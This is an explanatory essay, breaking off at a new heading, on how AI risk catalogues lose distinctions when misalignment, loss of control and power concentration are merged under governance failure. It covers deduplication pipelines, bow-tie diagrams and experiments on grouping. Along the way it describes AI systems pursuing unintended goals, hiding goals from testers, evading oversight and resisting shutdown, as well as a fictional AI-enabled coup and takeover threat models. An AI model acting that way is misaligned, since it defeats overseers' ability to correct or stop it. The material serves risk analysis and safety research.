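# What gets lost when catastrophic AI risks are merged into broad governance categories

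## AI risk catalogues and the risks at issue

An AI risk catalogue is a published list of the ways artificial intelligence could cause harm, sorted into categories that make up its taxonomy. An entry is one risk as a source document describes it, before anyone assigns it to a category. Researchers, governments, standards bodies and AI companies publish these catalogues, which vary widely in size. The largest public one, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Repository*, holds 1,725 entries from 74 documents, and its compilers offer it to developers, auditors, regulators and researchers as a common frame of reference. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists only four systemic risks, according to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025): cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

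Anyone compiling a catalogue from many documents will find the same risk described repeatedly in different words. Deduplication treats two or more entries as the same risk and keeps one. Category merging puts risks that had separate labels under one label, whether or not the original entries stay in the list. Both make a long list usable but can hide a difference that somebody later needs. The risks at issue here are misalignment, loss of control and power concentration. A compiler who wanted fewer headings could plausibly file all three under a fourth, governance failure. Whether compilers do so varies from one catalogue to the next.

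### From an entry to a decision

A catalogue describes what could go wrong in general. An organisation that uses one copies the entries that apply to it into a risk register, its running record of the risks it has decided to track. NIST's *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025), guidance from the US standards institute, sets out six steps for handling cybersecurity risks: identify the context, identify the risks, analyse them, prioritise them, respond, and monitor.

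Suppose a company runs an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) and finds a catalogue entry about AI systems that disable the software monitoring them. Staff first establish where the agent works and which laws apply. They then rewrite the entry as a scenario specific enough to analyse. NIST's example of a scenario is construction work that severs an unprotected fibre-optic cable and cuts off a firm's financial systems. Analysts estimate how likely the scenario is and how much damage it would do, then rank it by the product of the two, called the exposure. Managers choose a mitigation, an action that lowers the likelihood or the damage, and record its cost. They also name a risk owner, who is responsible for keeping the risk within agreed limits. They then monitor the risk and repeat the process when conditions change.

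The register has a column for each risk's category, which NIST describes as a way to consolidate several entries by common theme. Organisations mainly use categories above the level of single systems. Registers for single systems feed into registers for whole organisations, which feed into one for the enterprise, where staff aggregate the entries. At that level, NIST has senior managers set their risk appetite and spending for each type of risk.

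A broad category need not affect an individual entry, which keeps its own owner and mitigation, but it could matter a lot to executives who see only the totals. NIST suggests keeping a separate detail record for each risk, which would preserve the scenario behind the summary. All of this advice is about cybersecurity, though, and companies that develop advanced AI may work quite differently.

### The four risks

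Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. Sometimes developers reward a poor stand-in for what they want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science for policymakers, describes an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. In other cases the system learns the wrong lesson from its training. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. That mistake harmed no one, but a misaligned system becomes dangerous when it acts on its goal where it can do harm and people fail to stop it.

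Loss of control means that people become unable to direct, correct or stop AI systems. This can happen suddenly or gradually, and Chin treats the two forms as separate risks. In the sudden form, a single very capable system carries out a plan that ends in catastrophe. The gradual form does not require such a system. Firms replace workers with AI, the displaced workers can no longer afford what they need, and people end up with little say in an economy that runs largely without them. Chin places mitigations for the sudden form early, chiefly in halting development before a model becomes dangerous. That is hard to do for the gradual form because people want the capabilities that drive it. Mitigations for that form come later, in how society absorbs AI and protects livelihoods.

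Official definitions of loss of control differ, but most describe people losing control of an AI system. Some researchers doubt that this is the right starting point. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) starts by defining control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, since disruption alone may be enough. Control is also relative, so one group may still have it in a situation where another has lost it.

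Power concentration means that a person or small group uses AI to gain power that others can no longer check. *AI-enabled coups*, a post introducing a longer report, illustrates this with a story set in 2030. The head of a US government AI project replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He has those systems build a secret loyalty to him into every later generation, and the military deploys the results. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, combat robots surround the White House. Even dictators have needed soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom might refuse an order, and loyal AI could remove that need. Power can also become concentrated without a plotter. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, describes how unequal access to AI could give a few people, companies or countries a lead that compounds.

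Governance failure means that laws, regulators or internal oversight fail to manage AI risks. For example, a developer might drop a round of safety tests to keep up with a competitor, and the regulator might never find out because only the developer holds the records. This would be a governance failure even if the model turned out to be harmless. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists both competitive pressure and unequal access to information among the obstacles to managing AI risk.

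| Risk | What causes the harm | Is it intended? | Who loses control to whom | Who can act | Which mitigation fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | Training leaves a system with goals nobody chose | Not by the developers or users | Possibly nobody; at worst, people to the AI system | Mainly developers | More varied training, study of the model's internal workings, tests for hidden goals |
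| Loss of control | A system evades oversight, or people hand over decisions they cannot take back | Usually not, though someone can order it | Operators or whole societies, to AI systems or to no one | Developers and deployers; governments in the gradual form | Limits on access and permissions, monitoring; protection of livelihoods in the gradual form |
| Power concentration | People use AI to escape the checks on them | Often, though unequal access can also produce it | Citizens and institutions to a person or small group | Governments, armed forces, AI developers | Audits for secret loyalties, openness about capabilities, security against insiders |
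| Governance failure | Another danger passes a missing or weak check | Usually not | The public loses a check on developers and users | Legislators, regulators, company boards | Incident reporting, disclosure rules, independent audits |

### Where the risks overlap

The rows of the table overlap. Researchers most often explain loss of control as a result of misalignment. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews published threat models, which are accounts of how a harm could occur. In one of them, Cotra (2022) argues that the most straightforward way of building advanced AI would probably lead to loss of control unless developers take specific countermeasures, because current training methods unintentionally produce misalignment.

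The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three factors behind loss-of-control scenarios: the capability to undermine control, a propensity to use that capability, and a deployment that gives the system the opportunity. Misalignment supplies only the propensity, so it is not enough on its own. It is not strictly necessary either, because a person could instead instruct a system to undermine control, whether from malice or from a belief that humans should have less control over AI.

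Unlike misalignment, power concentration works best with AI systems that obey. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) makes this argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI powerful enough to dominate humanity. A fully aligned AGI pursues the goals of particular humans. Whoever held a monopoly on such systems would have far more power than any present technology can give, and the paper argues that plausibly no human can be trusted with it. If so, solving misalignment would not remove this danger and might increase it.

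Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, consider two risks that differ in who ends up in charge. In one, the first country to reach superintelligence uses it to dominate the others. In the other, the superintelligence escapes control and dominates everyone, including that country. A race between the United States and China makes both outcomes more likely, because each side has reason to cut corners on safety.

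There is a reasonable case against separating AI-enabled coups too cleanly from AI takeover. *AI-enabled coups* presents its threat model as closely analogous to the one for AI takeover, and finds that many of the same mitigations help with both. Audits can look for secret loyalties as well as hidden goals, and monitoring can catch suspicious behaviour whoever is behind it. A commenter on the post adds that a coup could lead to an AI takeover. Most people would oppose the coup, so its leader could not easily use them to oversee the AI systems, and would have to trust those systems just when they could seize power for themselves. Another exchange in the same discussion raises the case of AI systems that keep a human leader in place for as long as he is useful to them, which is hard to classify as either a human or an AI takeover.

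Bales describes further links. Powerful people may hand large amounts of power to the AI systems that work for them, which makes a takeover easier. And a society weakened by inequality, disinformation and repeated emergencies will be worse at recognising a danger and agreeing on a response. Governance failure comes late in that sequence, as a result of other harms.

Taxonomies also differ on where they place power concentration. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sorts risks by cause into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks, and it classes power concentration as systemic, emerging as fewer actors control AI. But a coup planned by an executive would fit better under misuse. If a catalogue has a single-code rule, which allows only one category per entry, its compilers have to choose between the two.

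### Causes, failed barriers and harms

Safety engineers use a bow-tie diagram to help with this sorting. The knot in the middle is the top event, the moment when people lose control of something dangerous but nobody has yet come to harm. DASA's *Chapter 14 Annex D*, guidance from the Australian military's aviation safety authority, gives the example of an engine failure, which is an unsafe state but not yet an accident. A line runs from each cause on the left to the knot, and from the knot to each consequence on the right. Controls, also called barriers, are drawn across these lines. Preventive controls on the left stop a cause from producing the top event, and recovery controls on the right limit the damage.

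The diagram has a separate place for the reasons a barrier might be weak. CAA's *Creating BowTies* (2020), a guide from the British civil aviation regulator, uses the term "escalation factor" for anything that might make a control less effective. DASA uses "defeating factor" and adds the rule "Causes are not control failures." A defeating factor weakens a barrier but cannot cause the top event by itself.

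AI researchers have taken up the bow-tie method. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) suggested using it to analyze a model copying itself during or just after training, with access barriers among the preventive controls. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it and several other engineering tools to advanced AI. Product teams can use it too. In *The Perils of Agency* (2026), an interview study, developers of AI agents filled in a bow-tie for a risk they had already tried to mitigate.

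Suppose a company lets an AI agent run its servers, and the top event is that staff can no longer stop the agent. One cause, on the left of the diagram, is misalignment. The agent has learned to finish its task no matter what, and a shutdown would prevent that. Another cause is an employee who orders the agent to resist. Testing before release and tight permissions are the preventive controls. The harms go on the right, perhaps a long outage or the loss of customers' data, and offline backups can limit them. Now suppose the law required an independent test and nobody enforced it. The unenforced law is a defeating factor attached to the testing barrier rather than a cause, because it did not give the agent its goal and would have led to no harm if the agent were well-behaved.

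A bow-tie for a seizure of power has a different top event and different causes, such as an executive who builds a secret loyalty into the company's models. The same unenforced law still belongs on it, because an independent test might also have found the loyalty. Governance failure can therefore accompany misalignment, loss of control or power concentration without being the same risk as any of them. The label is tempting because the missing barrier is the one thing these cases have in common. DASA similarly warns that combining several top events under one vague definition produces a confusing diagram that may not manage the specific risk.

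The sorting still takes judgement. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) places governance failure in a sequence of failing barriers, but it places technical alignment failure there too, although misalignment is a cause in the example above. It also counts unsafe deployment choices and fragmented responsibility among the things that can start a catastrophe, and other writers might well call those governance failures. Governance failure is therefore usually, but not always, a failed barrier. As *Risk assessment at AGI companies* points out, the bow-tie assumes a linear chain of causes and ignores interactions between them, so it suits a sudden loss of control much better than a gradual one.

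Sienicki and Sienicki conclude that misalignment, harmful use, organisational failure and competitive deployment need not share causes or call for the same safeguards. Their argument is conceptual and uses no data on what organisations do. It raises the questions of which of these distinctions disappear when compilers remove duplicates or merge categories, and whether organisations choose different mitigations as a result. Catalogues and the records of their revisions provide direct evidence on the first question. Nobody appears to have tested the second directly, so the evidence on it is indirect and comes from experiments on how people judge grouped risks, surveys of experts, and comparisons of what laws and company frameworks cover.

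## What is lost in theory when categories are merged

Suppose a draft catalogue has one entry about an AI system that hides its goals from testers and another about an executive who secretly makes a company's models loyal to him. Compilers who want a shorter list can merge the two in several ways. A later reader could easily undo some of these merges but would struggle to undo others.

### Four operations on a list of risks

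Deleting near-duplicates removes no risks from the catalogue unless the compilers mistake a distinct risk for a duplicate. In that case, a reader can find the deleted risk only in the original documents or in a log of deletions.

Adding a broader label such as "governance failure" above the existing labels leaves them in place, so a reader can still recover the distinction between them by looking one level down.

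Under a single-code rule, a coder can give each entry only one label, even when two fit. The executive's scheme, for example, fits both misuse and power concentration, but the catalogue would record only one of them. The MIT repository uses such a rule.

Widening a category's definition changes what it covers but leaves its label the same. If the definition of governance failure changes from "regulators and internal oversight fail to manage AI risks" to "people fail to keep AI in check", the category can also include misalignment and power concentration. This kind of change is the hardest to notice because the list of headings looks the same. It also means that counts made before the change can't be compared with counts made after it.

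| Operation | What the catalogue still holds | Can a reader recover the distinction? |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting near-duplicates | One of the entries | Only from the source documents or a log of deletions |
| Adding a broader label | All entries and all the old labels | Yes, fully |
| Single-code rule | The entry's text and one label | Partly, by reading the entry and coding it again |
| Widening a definition | The entries, under a label with a new meaning | Only with the old definition and the old codes, or by coding the entries again |

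These operations do more damage in combination. *Taxonomy-Aligned Risk Extraction from 10-K Filings with Autonomous Improvement Using LLMs* (2026) describes a system that extracts risks from US companies' annual reports, assigns each risk to a category, and keeps only the best match in each category, along with a supporting quotation. That is reasonable when a company has described the same cybersecurity risk in five ways. But if a catalogue of AI risks had a wide governance-failure category, the same rule would delete either the deceptive system or the scheming executive, however different their descriptions were. It would keep both if they were in separate, narrower categories.

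### How automated deduplication works

A list of 1,000 entries contains almost 500,000 pairs, so people who compile such lists often leave the first pass to software. *A systematic Approach to constructing a Chance-and-Risk Matrix for Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Salkić, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that shows the steps clearly. The pipeline processes the risks and opportunities that five companies report in public documents.

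A model first turns each item's short name into an embedding, here a list of 384 numbers that represents the text. The software then computes the cosine similarity of each two embeddings *a* and *b*, *a·b* / (|*a*||*b*|), which equals 1 when they point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. It links any two items that score above 0.85. Salkić and colleagues chose that threshold by judgement, without testing alternatives. They warn that a lower threshold risks conflating distinct items, while a higher one leaves more near-duplicates in the list.

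Entries connected by any chain of links then form one cluster. In an invented example, the entries are "AI system evades oversight", "AI developer evades oversight" and "AI developer evades regulation". The middle entry scores 0.87 against each of the others, which score only 0.70 against each other. All three still land in one cluster, which combines a loss-of-control risk with a governance failure. Salkić and colleagues acknowledge that chaining can produce overly large clusters when the documents are repetitive, and they suggest linking by average similarity instead.

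Finally, a language model reads the names and justifications in the cluster and writes one name for the whole cluster. For the invented entries, it might write "evasion of AI oversight". That name is accurate, but a reader couldn't tell from it whether to test the model or inspect the company.

The pipeline reduced 166,820 items to 76,207 by clustering them. A language model had already assigned every item to a detailed category, and in roughly half of the clusters the members did not all share the same category. Some of this variation is noise, since only 70.8% of the detailed labels passed an independent check. Salkić and colleagues also point out that the software clusters items by their short names, whereas the model that assigned the categories had the full context. The pipeline keeps a mixed cluster's original categories and source addresses, so an analyst could still separate its members.

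In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) applied a similar method to AI risks. They collected model cards, in which developers describe a model and its limits, from the sharing platform Hugging Face. They treated two mentions of risk as duplicates when their embedding similarity exceeded 0.85 and a separate score for similar phrasing reached 75, and kept the longer one. This step and the removal of copied text helped reduce 37,401 mentions to 2,863 unique risks.

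Software did only part of that work. One author reviewed the surviving entries category by category and removed repeats unless they added detail, and a second author checked the deletions. Because the review stayed within categories, it could not merge entries with different codes, but it also could not catch duplicates that had been coded differently.

Some methods fix the number of groups in advance. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025), a study of risks that users of language models report, does this and assigns every description to the nearest cluster centre. An unusual risk therefore joins a group even if it doesn't belong there, although the researchers discussed the resulting themes until they agreed on them.

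#### Similar words, different risks

The weakest step in these pipelines is the comparison, because embedding similarity can follow wording more closely than meaning. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) compared an instruction to withhold a study drug from participants with chest tightness with an instruction to administer it, and the pair had a similarity score of 0.96. A filter in LangChain, a toolkit for building AI applications, discards documents as redundant at 0.95. In Frias's tests, it dropped the document that disagreed with the other between 20% and 90% of the time. The software can also leave duplicates in the list, because a faithful restatement may share hardly any words with the original.

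A swap of roles is especially worrying for catastrophic AI risks. "A company uses an AI system to seize power" contains the same words as "An AI system uses a company to seize power", but the first describes power concentration and the second describes a loss of control.

*Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 embedding models on changes like this. Each model was given a sentence, a true paraphrase, and an altered version with a different meaning. The models rated the altered version at least as close to the original as the paraphrase in about 21% of cases for role swaps and about 29% for negation.

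The models still handled about four role swaps in five correctly, so these results don't show that deduplication usually goes wrong. Some models did far better than others, and the strongest ones Frias tested separated reversals from paraphrases fairly well when both shared the same number of words with the original. That audit had only ten pairs in each condition, and neither study used entries from a risk catalogue. Still, a high similarity score is a poor reason to delete an entry about a catastrophic risk unless a person has read both versions.

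### What a coarser label costs

Losing a distinction between risks matters for safety only if keeping it would have changed what someone did. Decision theory makes this precise by treating a category label as a signal. A manager who cannot observe the true risk directly chooses a mitigation based on the label.

*Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) ranks signals by what people can achieve with them. Signal A is at least as informative as signal B if, in every decision problem, any expected loss attainable with B is also attainable with A. Separate labels are at least as informative as a merged one by this definition, because anyone who sees them can ignore the differences and choose exactly as they would have with the merged label. If the separate labels are free and accurate, someone who chooses well will therefore have no higher expected loss with them than with the merged label.

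The reverse fails. A garbling is a signal that someone makes by coarsening or scrambling another one, and QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* gives the reason in a sentence: "a garbling cannot restore what it discards." In matrix form, let μ hold the probability of each label (the columns) given each true risk (the rows). Accurate separate labels for three risks make μ the identity matrix:

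μ = [[1, 0, 0], [0, 1, 0], [0, 0, 1]]

Merging the categories multiplies μ by a matrix Q that maps all three labels to one. The result, ν = μQ, is a column of three ones. Every true risk produces the same label, so no further transformation of that label can recover which risk produced it.

Blackwell's result gives the direction of the effect but not its size. Merging does no harm when one mitigation is best for every member of the merged category. For example, a company with separate labels for two kinds of fraudulent email can safely combine the labels if the same filter is the best response to both.

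An invented example shows what happens when the best mitigations differ. Suppose a company logs issues of misalignment, power concentration and governance failure equally often. Staff choose one mitigation for each issue based on the issue's label. The table gives the share of harm that each mitigation avoids.

| Mitigation | Misalignment | Power concentration | Governance failure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
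| Alignment testing | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Checks on who directs the model | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Outside oversight | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.33 |

With separate labels, staff choose the best mitigation in each column and avoid (0.6 + 0.5 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.57 of the harm on average. With one merged label, they have to choose the same mitigation for every column. The best one is outside oversight, which avoids 0.33 of the harm on average, so merging loses about two-fifths of the benefit.

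Merging the categories lowers the share of harm avoided from 0.6 to 0.2 for misalignment and from 0.5 to 0.2 for power concentration, while governance failures get the same treatment as before. Outside oversight is the best choice given the merged label, so someone who audited the decision would find nothing wrong with it.

Merging only two of the categories loses less than merging all three. If the company combines power concentration with governance failure, it avoids 0.47 of the harm. If it combines either of the other pairs, it avoids 0.43.

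The loss also depends on how common and how serious each risk is. If 80% of issues are governance failures and the other two risks make up 10% each, merging loses only 0.07. But if each of the rarer issues threatens ten times as much harm, merging lowers the share of total harm avoided from 0.56 to 0.31, about the same loss as in the original example. For catastrophic risks, counting issues without weighting them by harm would badly understate the loss.

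The example deliberately allows only one mitigation per issue, which makes the loss larger. An organisation that could use all three would lose much less, and a manager who opens the underlying entry may lose nothing. Experiments on grouping provide some evidence about whether people do look past a label.

### The case for merging

Real labels take time to assign and are sometimes wrong. They can also multiply until nobody can use them.

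In *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), a study of AI disclosures in annual reports, a model labelled 96 mentions of AI risk without preset categories. It produced 107 labels, including one for AI fraud exposure and another for generative-AI fraud risk. It is hard to imagine a safeguard that depends on the difference between those two. The researchers consolidated the labels by hand into eight broad themes. They judged that tracking risks over time would be impractical with unconsolidated labels.

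Such duplicates can distort a budget. If a register lists one possible outage as a model failure, an oversight failure and a supplier failure, each with an exposure of $1 million, the total is $3 million for a single outage. Duplicates can also make raw counts misleading. Of the model cards that Rao and colleagues found with a risk section, 96% had a section that exactly duplicated another, so a count of mentions would largely have measured how often developers copy text.

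Merging categories can also help when attention is limited. *The Extreme Points of Fusions* (2024) shows mathematically that sorting things into categories, each with one representative member, can be the best strategy for someone who can acquire or process only a limited amount of information. An executive with an hour to review the whole risk register may well make better decisions with ten headings than with two hundred.

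Even so, the categories that work best for a busy reader may work badly for rare risks. Fryer and Jackson (2008), in *A Categorical Model of Cognition and Biased Decision Making*, found that an optimal categorisation tends to lump together the types of object people encounter less often, which makes people's predictions about those objects less accurate. No AI takeover or AI-enabled coup has yet happened, so a scheme based on past experience would tend to put the two together.

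*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a similar trade-off in categorizing AI systems. Good categories speed up early decisions about which uses and boundaries to examine. But poorly specified ones can lead to the wrong decisions, and companies may exploit loose definitions to reduce their regulatory burden.

#### When coders make mistakes

Reliability is perhaps the strongest argument for broad labels. Salkić and colleagues found that 70.8% of detailed labels were correct, compared with 89.4% of broad ones. The recurring errors involved items that plausibly belonged to two categories, such as disruptions that were both operational and financial.

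Rao and colleagues found something similar with AI risks. They had a language model sort entries from the MIT repository into its seven broad domains, and the model's labels matched the human labels 83% of the time. Many of the mismatches were arguable. One entry concerned an ideal system used for a purpose its creators did not intend. The model put it under malicious use, while the repository lists it under AI system safety. Both labels are defensible, so two coders who must each pick only one could reasonably disagree.

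How unreliable would labels have to be before merging paid off? Return to the invented example and suppose that a share *e* of issues get the wrong label, with the errors falling evenly on the two wrong ones. Staff still apply whichever mitigation matches the label. A correctly labelled issue avoids 0.567 of the harm on average and a mislabelled one avoids 0.117, so the expected result is:

0.567(1 − *e*) + 0.117*e* = 0.567 − 0.45*e*

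This stays above the merged label's 0.333 until about 52% of issues are mislabelled (*e* ≈ 0.52). With the 29% error rate that Salkić and colleagues found for detailed labels, separate labels would still avoid 0.44. If every error fell on the more damaging of the two wrong labels, the break-even error rate would fall to about 47%. Even perfect separate labels are worth paying for only if they cost less than 0.23 of the harm at stake in an average issue.

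Staff who knew the error rate could do better than follow the labels blindly. They would switch to outside oversight for issues labelled "power concentration" once errors passed 50%, and for those labelled "misalignment" at about 53%. They would then never do worse than with the merged label. In the example, broad labels lead to better results only when people keep relying on detailed labels that are very unreliable.

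Blackwell's argument covers only merging that happens after the coding. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017) shows that discarding detail before a noisy step can sometimes lead to better decisions than passing all of it through. In principle, then, a team with error-prone coders might gain by asking them to make fewer distinctions from the start. Whether it would gain in practice depends on which mistakes the coders make and how serious each one is.

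### Grouping without losing information

Compilers can have most of these benefits without discarding the finer distinctions, most simply by giving an entry several labels. The executive's scheme could then appear under both misuse and power concentration, and a search for either would find it. Category totals would add up to more than the number of entries, so compilers would need to count the entries separately. Salkić and colleagues name multiple labels as a future improvement to their pipeline.

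Another design records a risk's attributes alongside its category. *The optimality of coarse categories in decision-making and information storage* (2016) explains why this is efficient. If each criterion *i* sorts items into *eᵢ* categories, then *n* criteria together can separate up to *e₁ × e₂ × … × eₙ* groups. For example, three yes-or-no questions can distinguish eight kinds of risk, while the coder chooses between only two options at a time.

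Chin developed such a scheme for catastrophic AI risks in 2025, with seven attributes:

- **Intent:** whether someone means to cause the harm.
- **Competency:** whether the harm comes from what the AI can do or from its failures.
- **Entity:** whether humans, AI systems or a combination of the two give rise to the risk.
- **Polarity:** whether it involves a single agent or interactions among several.
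- **Linearity:** whether the harm follows a direct causal chain or emerges from feedback and interactions.
- **Reach:** whether the harm stays with those involved or spills over to others.
- **Order:** whether the harm is a direct effect or a consequence of an earlier one.

Coders need to learn only 15 values, which can be combined in 192 ways. Chin also lets them rate an attribute "variable" when it has no fixed value for a risk. Four of the attributes clearly separate sudden from gradual loss of control, and each points to its own mitigations.

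| Attribute | Sudden loss of control | Gradual loss of control | Examples of mitigations that Chin links to the attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Variable | Unintentional | For unintentional harm, better accountability and analysis of what caused past incidents |
| Entity | AI | Variable | For risks from AI, systems that do not act as agents and better visibility into those that do |
| Polarity | Single agent | Multi-agent | For several agents, maps of how they interact |
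| Linearity | Linear | Non-linear | Traditional risk techniques for linear risks; analysis of the whole system for non-linear ones |

A "loss of control" label alone would hide all four differences. If the attributes are listed beside it, a manager who sees "multi-agent" and "non-linear" has a reason to study how systems interact, even if the entry is filed under governance failure. The intent and entity attributes would also distinguish a typical case of misalignment, which is unintended and arises in the AI, from a coup that a person plans.

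Attributes also have weaknesses. Using them takes judgement, and Chin acknowledges that the choice of dimensions is subjective. The ratings are not entirely consistent either. Chin rates competency and order as variable when discussing gradual loss of control, but lists the same risk as competent and first-order in the summary.

Very different risks can also share a profile. Chin observes that AI-enabled surveillance and control, which could support authoritarian regimes, has attributes similar to those of chemical and biological weapons, although the harm comes about differently. The mitigations therefore differ too, since vaccines can protect people from some biological weapons but not from a surveillance state. The scheme helps with this by pairing the attributes with models of how a harm unfolds, which a manager can use to choose mitigations for a particular scenario.

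If compilers keep the original wording of every entry, including those they judged to be duplicates, someone can later correct errors in any of these designs, for example by separating the deceptive system from the scheming executive and coding them again. The text takes little space to store, but it helps only if whoever chooses the mitigation, or someone advising them, reads it.

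## Experiments on how grouping changes judgements of risk and spending

Blackwell's result applies to people who choose well with the labels they have. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested how real people behave, usually by showing two groups the same possibilities under different headings and comparing their answers. If researchers assign people to the groups at random, a reliable difference in the answers comes from the headings.

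### Branches missing from a fault tree

A fault tree is a diagram that divides a failure into its possible causes. In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein used one for a car that won't start. The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, ignition, fuel system, other engine problems, and vandalism) and a seventh for "all other problems". Students estimated each branch's share of starting failures.

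Some participants saw a shorter tree of reasons a car might not start, without the branches for the starting system, ignition and vandalism. People with the full tree had put 39% of failures under those three branches and about 8% under "all other problems". People with the shorter tree should therefore have put about 47% under "all other problems", but they put only 14%. They assigned most of the missing failures to the causes still listed, and gave the battery 43%, compared with 26% in the full tree. Experienced mechanics did better, but they still raised "all other problems" by only about half as much as they should have.

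Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*. People might not think of causes that aren't listed, they might be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or they might trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. The results supported the first two but not the third.

In risk catalogues, this applies mainly to deleted risks. If someone compiling a catalogue mistakes a distinct risk for a duplicate and removes it, an "other risks" line probably won't remind readers of it. Merging is different because a named heading still covers the risk.

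Two other results from Fischhoff and colleagues are more relevant to merging categories. People rated a cause as more important when its branch was split into two, but adding more detail to the tree had only small effects. A broad label with careful subcategories preserves all the information, as explained in the previous section, but readers may still give the risks inside it less weight than if those risks had separate top-level headings.

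### Listing the parts of a category

Support theory explains why splitting a category has this effect. According to Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, people judge the probability of a description of an event, and two descriptions of the same event can lead to different judgements. Let *s*(A) be the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for description A, and *s*(B) the strength for its alternative B. The judged probability of A rather than B is:

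P(A, B) = *s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B))

Now suppose A is a broad category made up of A₁ and A₂, which cannot both occur. Naming the parts brings more evidence to mind, or at least no less:

*s*(A) ≤ *s*(A₁) + *s*(A₂)

Listing the parts therefore tends to raise the judged probability of the whole. Listing the parts of the alternative lowers it.

In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, 120 Stanford students estimated the probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a particular cause. Their average estimate for natural causes was 58%. When they judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their estimates added up to 73%, which was closer to the true figure of about 92%.

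The students attributed 32% of deaths to unnatural causes as a single category. When accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes were estimated separately, the total rose to 53%, although the true figure was about 8%. Splitting the category therefore made this estimate much worse, whereas it had improved the estimate for natural causes. There are no mortality tables for AI takeovers or AI-enabled coups, so nobody can check whether estimating them separately makes judgements of their risk more or less accurate.

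Assessors can reduce the problem by changing how they ask the question. Tversky and Koehler found a smaller excess when people judged frequencies instead of probabilities. A company might therefore do better to ask how many of 100 similar deployments would go wrong than to ask for the chance that a single deployment will.

### The pull towards equal shares

People who know little about a set of possibilities often start by treating them as equally likely. Psychologists call this an ignorance prior. It depends on how many possibilities a person has in mind, which a small change of wording can alter. Fox and Rottenstreich (2003), in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, asked some people for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the coming week. That wording suggests two outcomes, that Sunday is hotter or it isn't, and so a prior of 1/2. They asked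 others for the probability that the hottest day would be Sunday, which suggests seven outcomes and a prior of 1/7. The two questions are logically the same, but people gave higher answers to the first.

The name for this effect is partition dependence. In five studies, Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, found it in the kind of task that professional risk analysts set, where an assessor assigns probabilities to a complete list of events that exclude one another. They suggest that assessors start from equal probabilities and then adjust too little for what they know. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models a judged probability as a mixture of the support for an event and a pull towards equality. A simple version is:

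judged probability = (1 − *w*)*p* + *w*/*n*

Here *p* is what the assessor would say without the pull, *n* is the number of categories, and *w* is the strength of the pull.

Suppose a hypothetical assessor believes that 85% of next year's serious AI incidents will be cyberattacks and that misalignment, power concentration and governance failure will account for 5% each. If *w* is 0.3, the assessor will give each of the three rarer risks 11% when there are four headings, or 33% in total. If a single heading covers all three, it will get 25.5%. The assessor believes the total is 15%, so both lists inflate the rarer risks, and the longer list inflates them more. Merging would make this assessor's answers more accurate, provided the original belief was right.

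Two studies in *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found that people's probability judgments depended on how the possible outcomes were grouped (partition dependence), even when people stated a lower and an upper probability instead of a single number.

#### A larger replication

Fox and Rottenstreich's original groups were small, with 20 to 74 students each. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, repeated four of the studies with 603 Americans recruited online. They assigned 300 people to wordings that suggest two outcomes and 303 to wordings that suggest more. The table gives the average probability for the first five questions and the share of people who chose the riskier option for the last question.

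| Question | Wording that suggests two outcomes | Wording that suggests more | Reliable difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather, one day out of seven | 32% | 27% | Yes |
| Sports, one outcome out of seven | 28% | 25% | In one of two tests |
| Business, one outcome out of 30 | 20% | 18% | No |
| Weather, five days out of seven | 57% | 67% | Yes |
| Job offer, one candidate out of ten | 60% | 48% | Yes |
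| Choosing an uncertain, higher payment | 21% | 24% | No |

In the second weather question, the equal share is five-sevenths (71%), which is more than half. The effect reversed, as the theory predicts. This is good evidence against the simpler idea that one style of wording always produces higher numbers.

Most answers were still far from the equal shares. Ding and Feldman also found weaker effects than the original study did. They call the replication mostly successful, but an online atlas of replications lists the outcome as mixed.

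The last row matters most for safeguards because it is the only one in which people made a choice. In the original study, 23% took the uncertain payment under one wording and 11% under the other. The replication found no reliable difference. One possible reason is that the original participants knew some of them would receive what they chose, whereas Ding and Feldman paid everyone a fixed amount. Even so, grouping may change people's estimates without changing their choices.

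### Spreading money over the headings

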